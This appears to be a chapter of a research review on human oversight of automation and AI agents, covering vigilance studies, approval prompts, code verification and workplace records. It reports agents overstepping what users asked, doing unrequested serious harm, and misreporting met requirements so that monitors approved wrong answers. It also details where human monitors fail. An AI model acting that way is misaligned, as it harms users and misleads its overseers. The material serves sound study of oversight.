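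Pilots show similar gaps in awareness. *Thoughts in flight* describes experiments in which pilots using high levels of automation could not answer basic questions about their situation or did not know where they were. In *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness*, researchers from NASA and California State University Long Beach had commercial pilots resolve conflicts between aircraft on crossing paths. The pilots knew more about the situation when they worked out the solution themselves or with the software than when the software did it alone.

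But the effects depend on which parts of a task the machine takes over. Endsley and David Kaber divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and varied which of these the computer did. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they report that people gained most from automation that carried out the chosen action, as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice between options improved situation awareness, perhaps because it left people more time to look around, but improved performance only slightly.

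In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2013), Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors pooled 18 experiments to look for a general pattern. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation. Systems that only gather information rank low, those that also interpret it rank higher, and those that choose an action or carry it out rank higher still. They then checked whether each outcome tended to rise or fall as the degree of automation increased.

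More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a system moved from interpreting information to choosing what to do. The agent in the payments office is well past that point, but a program that only showed each invoice beside its order and marked the differences would not reach it.

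More automation can still be better despite this trade-off. If an agent gets nearly every payment right, the office may reasonably accept a slower recovery from the few it gets wrong, unless a single wrong payment could ruin the office.

Johnson (2025) still describes these results as "clear trade-offs", but Jamieson and Skraaning have "lingering questions" about whether such a ranking can support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness. A ranking records which condition had more automation but not how much more, so a small step in one experiment counts the same as a large step in another. They also looked separately at the experiments in complex work settings. In their own studies of licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator, the expected trade-off did not appear. Procedures, alarms and colleagues may help trained crews keep track of what is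 happening in ways unavailable to a student at a desktop simulation.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied operators in industrial plants, predicted much of this before most of the experiments took place. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are an arbitrary collection of the hardest ones, and must also watch the machine.

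Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, argued that nobody can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. She added that someone then has to notice when the alarm fails, and that an operator will not watch an alarm that has worked for years. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Her half-hour limit is too strict, because Mackworth's own data showed only a modest decline in vigilance. But the problem of noticing a failed alarm does not depend on that limit, and Parasuraman and his colleagues later found the same problem in the laboratory.

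Even an operator who never tired could not check the computer's decisions as they happened, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. She can only judge at a more general level whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the company automated them because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what she should base her judgement on. Anyone deciding whether to release an AI agent faces the same question.

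Taking over from automation is also difficult because manual skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves fade without use. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in during an emergency has no such time. Something is probably already wrong with the plant, so she needs more skill than usual, but she is out of practice. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later plants would have no such skills to draw on.

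She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and said it gave operators no chance to acquire the abilities the responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to procedures and training. According to the paper, engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to control, although their own solutions work only because people adapt.

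### Training with failures and taking back control

If people stop checking because they have never seen the machine fail, showing them failures during training could help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the program give wrong diagnoses, while the experimenters only warned the others that it could. Those who had seen the failures later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. When the program finally gave a wrong diagnosis in the main session, five of the 24 followed it, and those five tended to be the ones who had checked least.

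Training people about the bias itself has had narrower success. In the study of pairs by Skitka and colleagues, lessons on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, plausibly because a recommendation gives a person something to question, while a missed alert gives her no reason to check. Parasuraman and Manzey state in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both findings can hold if training reduces errors without eliminating them.

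Bainbridge pointed out that trainers can only simulate faults they know about, so she wanted them to teach general strategies for solving problems instead of responses to particular faults. She also thought it was a mistake to make a working system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She mentioned a study in which the whole system performed worse with computer help, because the operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer.

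She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a very similar idea in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Their participants did the tracking and fuel tasks in three 30-minute sessions while an automated routine controlled the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then handed them back. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took over. The gauges stayed automated throughout for everyone else.

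All the groups were poor at catching the routine's failures for the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over caught significantly more failures than before, and the improvement carried over into the later periods of automation.

It is uncertain why this worked. The comparison group had no change of activity, so part of the benefit may have come from the break in routine, as it did for people who rested during Mackworth's clock test. People who took over also had to deal with every malfunction, not only the few that the routine missed, so for ten minutes targets were common, much as they were in the short bursts that helped people searching for rare targets. A payments office could copy the arrangement fairly cheaply by having the reviewer process twenty invoices herself each morning. This would keep her familiar with normal invoices, though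 nobody has shown that the benefit would last until an error arrived two days later.

Selecting only the people who monitor poorly is less practical outside a laboratory, where nobody has a list of the errors they missed.

### What a simulator leaves out

No simulator can reproduce years of uneventful work. An experimenter who has a participant for one afternoon has to make something go wrong that afternoon, and participants can guess this. Airline pilots in particular associate simulators with things going wrong. Participants are therefore probably more alert than they would be on an ordinary workday, and may do worse at work than in the simulator. Even with an experimenter sitting behind them, the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed a quarter of their callouts.

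Other differences point the opposite way. Participants have less reason to try, because missing a gauge in a simulator can't kill anyone or get them fired. Many are students who learned the task that day. Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear operators suggests that results from simple simulations may not carry over to experienced crews. Findings can also be inconsistent for a single kind of machine. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more once the automation was on, while others did not.

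The percentages in these experiments therefore poorly predict how many errors a particular office or cockpit crew will miss. The comparisons between conditions are more useful, because everyone in an experiment faces the same artificial situation. Under otherwise similar conditions, steady automation made people worse at catching its failures, and an aid made them worse at noticing what it overlooked.

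Simulator experiments only test failures that somebody thought of beforehand. They can miss errors like NSF's payment to the wrong Aerospace, which happened while the payment system was working as its designers intended.

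## Experiments with people checking the work of AI agents

In most simulator experiments, the automation did one narrow job, such as correcting a gauge, and participants knew roughly what a failure would look like. An AI agent can do almost anything a person can do with a computer, so its mistakes are much more varied. People also have to check both the actions an agent proposes, such as running a command, and the work it finishes, such as a program or a report. They can refuse a proposed action before it takes effect. Determining whether finished work is correct is called verification.

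### Approving actions one at a time

The payments reviewer's 14% hit rate comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study with its agent, Claude Code. The agent asked the testers' permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

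The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and risky ones, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

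The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of them. Using both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default in place of manual approval, so it had an interest in manual approval doing badly. The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where the code was not theirs and a destructive command could not delete anything valuable. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own projects, although Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use.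 Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline during sessions is based on comparing different people. If people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

The comparison with the classifier covers only one kind of danger. Anthropic designed the classifier to block commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and tested it on obviously dangerous commands. But a command that is harmless in general can be wrong for a particular user, for example if it deletes an old draft she meant to keep. The classifier's 89% is also hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These are good reasons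 not to treat 13.6% as a general fact about human reviewers, but they don't come close to explaining a gap of 75 percentage points on the commands Anthropic tested.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group saw a plain-language description of every action and had to allow or refuse it. They blocked 60% of the overreaching actions and refused only 6% of the ones the task required. These rates give a signal-detection d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7, meaning that the group as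 a whole could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approving.

Overreach was common in this experiment, and the session involved only 18 decisions, so people had little chance to get used to approving everything. Some of the approvals were not really mistakes. Of the 34 people in the group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked it to, but many people would be happy for an assistant to do that. Excluding this call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

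Another group in Yan's experiment set rules before the day began. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first, or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when the assistant asked. They blocked only 40% of the overreach, significantly less than the people who approved each action. It isn't clear why. Some of this group joined late and without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people protect themselves better by deciding in advance, at least when the rules let them avoid deciding.

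### Verifying code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people checking finished code. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

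Participants dealt readily with the visible failures, since they could not move on until the checks passed. They found and fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They were nearly as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they caught one. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.30 for the silent defects they resolved and 4.12 for those they did not. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 unresolved defects.

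Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three things that people call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully someone thinks she has checked. Behavioural oversight is what she visibly does, such as opening the code, running an example or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether she finds and fixes the defect. An organisation can easily ask people about perceived oversight and log behavioural oversight, but neither shows whether they are finding and fixing defects.

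Much of the behavioural oversight in this study was ineffective. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this error, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero.

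The people who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking, so judging reviewers by their keystrokes would be misleading. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the people who caught defects from those who missed them. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Someone who caught one defect and missed another usually rated herself as more thorough on the one she caught.

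More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so delegating work to them does not seem to teach people how to check it.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits older research on complacency. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed.

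The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. Some also said they would have checked more if the work had mattered.

### Giving people a better view of what the agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of whether people catch more of an agent's errors when a clearer display makes its work easier to follow. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web on a person's behalf. The system shows the agent's plan, a written log of every action and a series of screenshots.

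In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the agents' logs long and repetitive, and many looked only at the final result unless something in it seemed odd.

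The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the log. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the steps looked like the ones they would have taken themselves, which is weak evidence that the agent carried them out correctly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

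For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification, with links from each requirement to the part of the log that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48.

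The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. That small gain, two more correct judgements, came from rejecting fewer good answers. The people who accepted wrong answers became more confident in them, with average ratings rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

A likely reason is that the new display relied on the agent's own account. The researchers marked each requirement with a tick, a question mark or a cross according to what the agent had reported. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

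Other research has found the same weakness when people get help from the system they are checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test with 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, which are cases that organisations might well pass to a person. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model's answer was right, but by 5 points, which could have been chance, on the 76 questions where it was wrong.

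### Whether better AI makes people check less

Before companies had AI agents to supervise, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes its users less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to decide, for 44 job applications, whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey of adults that had included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Others received recommendations from a program that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. He told these recruiters how accurate their program was, and they practised with it before the 32 judgements that counted.

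This experiment is weak evidence that recruiters made worse decisions with the better AI, though people often cite it as showing that. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 75.4% with the 75% program and about 74.4% with the 85% program. The difference between the two programs could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the worse program did better by a margin at the edge of statistical significance.

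The effect on time was much clearer. Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application with the worse program, about 19 seconds with the better one, and 20 seconds with no AI. So the difference between the two programs came almost entirely from the worse one making recruiters take longer. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application, did not differ reliably.

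Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. The better program alone was right 85% of the time, and the recruiters lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points when they overruled it. Users of the nearly perfect program were told it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still reached only about 85%. If accuracy is all that matters, the recruiters intervened too much. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two imperfect programs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One said the program had performed "very well" and the other said "well", so nobody can tell which difference made the recruiters slow down. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

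A later experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), supports parts of both arguments. People judged whether statements were true, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua had predicted, but this made little difference to their accuracy. The larger problem was that they trusted their own judgement too much. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate in those cases made almost no further improvement.

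People can also rely too much on an AI. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose a move on their own and then made a final choice with an AI's help. After 20 rounds, the AI's advice became much worse. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five rounds and recovered only to 33% in the five after that. People's unaided first choices were no worse than before, so they still had the same ability but were letting bad advice override it.

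These results are compatible if people adjust their reliance on an AI slowly and crudely. They would then stick to their own opinions too often when the AI is reliable, and keep following it after it becomes less reliable. In a payments office where the agent is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer who overruled it as freely as the recruiters did would stop far more good payments than bad ones. She has to check carefully and also know when her own judgement is better than the agent's.

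### Inattention and inability

The share of errors that people caught varied widely between the experiments.

| Experiment | What people checked | How common errors were | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands a coding agent wanted to run | One in a session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed basic checks | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers from a web-browsing agent | Half of answers | 54% |
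| Yan, group approving every action | An assistant's everyday actions | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

People did worst where errors were rarest, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. But the experiments also differed in the difficulty of the errors, the skill of the participants and the instructions they were given, so the table cannot show how much rarity mattered. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were coding and had to answer prompts along the way. The participants in the third display study only had to decide whether an answer was right, and knew that it might be wrong, but still missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

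A person can miss an error because she isn't paying attention or because she lacks the evidence or skill to recognise it. In signal detection theory, this inability is low sensitivity, whereas inattention looks like a lapse or a very lenient standard for approval. Experimenters could separate the two by showing people the same item again, giving them plenty of time, and asking directly whether it is wrong. If someone still cannot see the error, inattention was not the only reason she missed it.

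Anthropic does not report such a test. The drop from 17% to 5% suggests fading attention, since the commands presumably did not become harder to understand. But even early in a session, more than four in five testers approved the command, and some of them may not have known what it would do. Approval prompts often do not make this clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them. For example, a prompt might ask for permission to run a setup script, which sounds routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and even the most attentive reader cannot judge that code from the prompt.

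Some people have the skill to check an agent's work but do not always use it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The data are self-reported and the sample was not representative, but lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for developers who review code carefully.

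In their study of silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt broke down, which allows a rough count of the causes. Participants failed to resolve 43 defects. In six of these cases, they did nothing beyond the compulsory check, which looks like inattention or a lack of effort. In another 14, they examined a risk specific to the task and still failed. Five of them tested for the wrong problem, five produced evidence of the defect without recognising it, and four recognised the defect but failed to fix it. More attention might have helped some of them, but most seem to have lacked knowledge. In the remaining 23 cases, participants made only generic checks. These are the hardest to classify, because the participants may not have bothered to think of a better test or may not have known how.

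The two explanations overlap in those 23 cases. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports several experiments in which people seemed to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. When the AI's explanations were easier to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Someone who has five minutes to verify a result that takes an hour to check will look inattentive, even if her real problem is how long the checking takes.

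Breaks, planted errors or fewer prompts may help a person who has stopped looking, but they will not help someone who cannot recognise the error. In one arrangement that Yan tested, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and left people with ten decisions, including all seven that involved overreach. They blocked 54% of the overreach, no better than the 60% blocked by people who had to answer all 18 prompts. Tiredness was probably not the problem, since even 18 prompts are few.

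Someone who cannot tell whether an agent's work is correct needs better evidence or more skill. Skill can improve with practice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people who checked facts for a living or for pay raised their unaided accuracy from 75% to 83% between two rounds of experiments. In the first round, the AI assistance that helped them most showed evidence without the model's conclusion. By the second round, it no longer made a measurable difference. Better evidence must come from a source other than the agent's account of itself. Otherwise, people become more confident without catching more errors, as they did with the redesigned display.

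For the payments office, a summary in which the agent reports that the payee matches the order is therefore nearly worthless as a check. The reviewer needs to see the invoice and the order. Having her approve the month's payments as one batch would make it easier to stay attentive, because she would make one decision instead of 10,000. But to make that decision well, she would still need evidence about the batch that the agent had not produced.

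## Records of human monitoring in real workplaces

Most people in these experiments knew they were being studied, and few did the task for more than one session. Workplace records cover people who do the job for months or years, with real code, patients and clients at stake. But nobody planted the errors, so the records rarely list every error a reviewer could have caught.

### Approving, rejecting and interrupting coding agents

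Coding agents leave unusually detailed records because the software can log each approval prompt and the user's answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of plans. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and the user can edit, approve or reject it before work starts. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company introduced plans because repeated prompts slow people down and users sometimes stop paying attention to them.

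Approval rates alone are not enough to tell whether people ignore prompts and read plans carefully. Suppose 3% of the agent's proposals are bad. A perfect reviewer who refuses only those approves 97%, and so does a user who refuses 3% at random without reading anything. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click through by reflex.

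The contrast with plans is also weaker than it looks, because a plan contains more to object to. If a user objects to 3% of single actions, and a plan bundles sixteen such actions to which her objections are independent, she will object to 39% of plans without being any more attentive. She may also reject a good plan because reading it made her realise she wanted something else. The 39% shows that people use plans to steer the agent, which is encouraging for release decisions, but it does not show that they find errors in the plans.

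Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. This can be sensible on a disposable machine that holds nothing valuable, but these users have stopped approving actions, whatever the product's default setting.

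People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.

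Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and intervene when something goes wrong. But part of the increase in interruptions follows automatically, because someone who approves every action can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. New users approve more partly because the software asked for approval by default at the time. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like the agent, and those who distrusted it may have quit long before.

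The number of times users interrupt an agent is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, because they were watching less closely, or both.

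Experienced users therefore seem to be moving from approving towards monitoring, which people did badly in the laboratory. But programmers have an advantage over someone watching Mackworth's clock, because they can run the finished code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

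### Harm in sessions with and without manual approval

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces the human approver with a classifier. Anthropic compared the two by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database.

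In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. These users were doing their own work, unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and manual approval still failed to prevent some serious harm.

The gap between the two figures is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people were as good as the classifier at stopping it.

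Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic does not say how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

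Many users had written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt, so some of the harmful commands in the manual sessions may have run without anyone being asked. Auto mode sets the broadest of these rules aside. Part of the gap may therefore come from the rules people wrote and not from how carefully they read prompts.

The grading adds some uncertainty, because a model had to judge whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier also has difficulty judging this, and that in most of the misses examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. If the grading model counted clicking "approve" as a request, it would have missed some harm in the manual sessions and made manual approval look better than it was.

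Anthropic also gives a false-alarm rate for an earlier version of the classifier, which helps in judging the classifier's 89% hit rate in the experiment. The earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. These rates give a d′ of about 3.6, roughly what the payments reviewer would need to catch nine in ten errors with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But 52 actions is a small sample, and it excludes errors that nobody noticed, because it consists of actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

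### Clerks who rarely overruled a computer

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups according to their supposed employment potential. The group determined what help a person could apply for. About a third were in the lowest group, which in practice got almost no help. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software calculated a group, and the counsellor could accept or change it.

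According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors changed the software's result in only 0.58% of cases. Almost half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a result at least once, so the low rate wasn't due to not knowing how. Changing a result took more effort and was riskier than accepting it, which required nothing further. To change one, a counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a green warning that the system registered all changes.

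Counsellors were also short of time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* likewise attributes the low number of changes mostly to lack of time, and adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In effect, counsellors had to answer for a decision only when they disagreed with the computer.

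The 0.58% figure understates how much the counsellors influenced the results. They decided how to phrase the questions and which preset answers to tick, and clients could not see the options. The 22 possible answers to a question about what made it hard to find work did not include homelessness. For a homeless client, a counsellor might tick "too much competition", or make sure that the client ended up in the lowest group whatever the score. When a counsellor chooses answers to produce a particular group, the system records agreement even though the counsellor has overruled the software.

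In a later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors were critical of the software but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. Nobody knows how many results should have been changed. But in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so it's hard to believe that their staff agreed with more than 99% of the results.

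People who examined the system as a whole had more effect than the counsellors who checked individual results. AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination, for example because the scoring rules treated women differently from men. Counsellors would have struggled to discover this from individual interviews. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should not have set the scope of the data without an act of parliament, and the government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

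### Doctors and 1.2 seconds per claim

The time a reviewer spends on each case can reveal more than how often she approves. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of the US health insurer Cigna and its PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis". According to Becker's summary, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit."

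Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Cigna Healthcare (2023) said PxDx was simple software that matched codes to speed up payments to doctors for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and that it was not artificial intelligence or even an algorithm. By the company's account, which Becker's also reported, it covered about 50 services, such as vitamin D screening and chemical peels. If the codes matched, Cigna paid automatically. If they didn't, the claim went to a doctor for individual review, in batches of no more than 50.

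Cigna later asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the system. The company says the system never denies patients care, because the review takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*).

If Cigna's explanation is right, the speed did less harm than the headlines suggested, but the explanation does not show that the doctors checked much. An average of 1.2 seconds may include a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones, but the doctors cannot have read the patient's file in most cases. A doctor might need only a second to confirm that two codes do not match. In that case, the software had already made the decision, and the doctor's approval added very little.

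### Alarms that are nearly always false

Bainbridge argued that an automatic alarm should do the monitoring when very little happens. Intensive care units work this way. Machines track each patient's heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure and sound an alarm when a reading looks dangerous. Nurses do not have to watch the screens, but they do have to respond to the alarms, most of which are false.

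Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers judged that 89% of 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms were false. Most of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm, were for episodes too brief to need treatment.

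Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after hearing too many alarms that need no action. In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work and found that fewer than 1% of alarms called for any action. The typical response time was about ten minutes, and it rose from about six minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14 in the eighth.

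That looks like a vigilance decrement, though nurses may also have had more to do later in the shift. A slow response is not necessarily careless, because when more than 99% of alarms need no action, a nurse who hurried to every one would have little time for other patient care. Nurses evidently did not ignore alarms altogether, since they responded to those for potentially lethal heart rhythms in about a minute. Drew and colleagues traced many of the unnecessary alarms to poorly chosen settings, which hospitals can adjust.

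The payments office would face the same problem if software warned the reviewer about suspicious invoices. Even if the software caught every wrong payment, a false-alarm rate of 1% would make 91% of its warnings false, a slightly higher share than for heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care.

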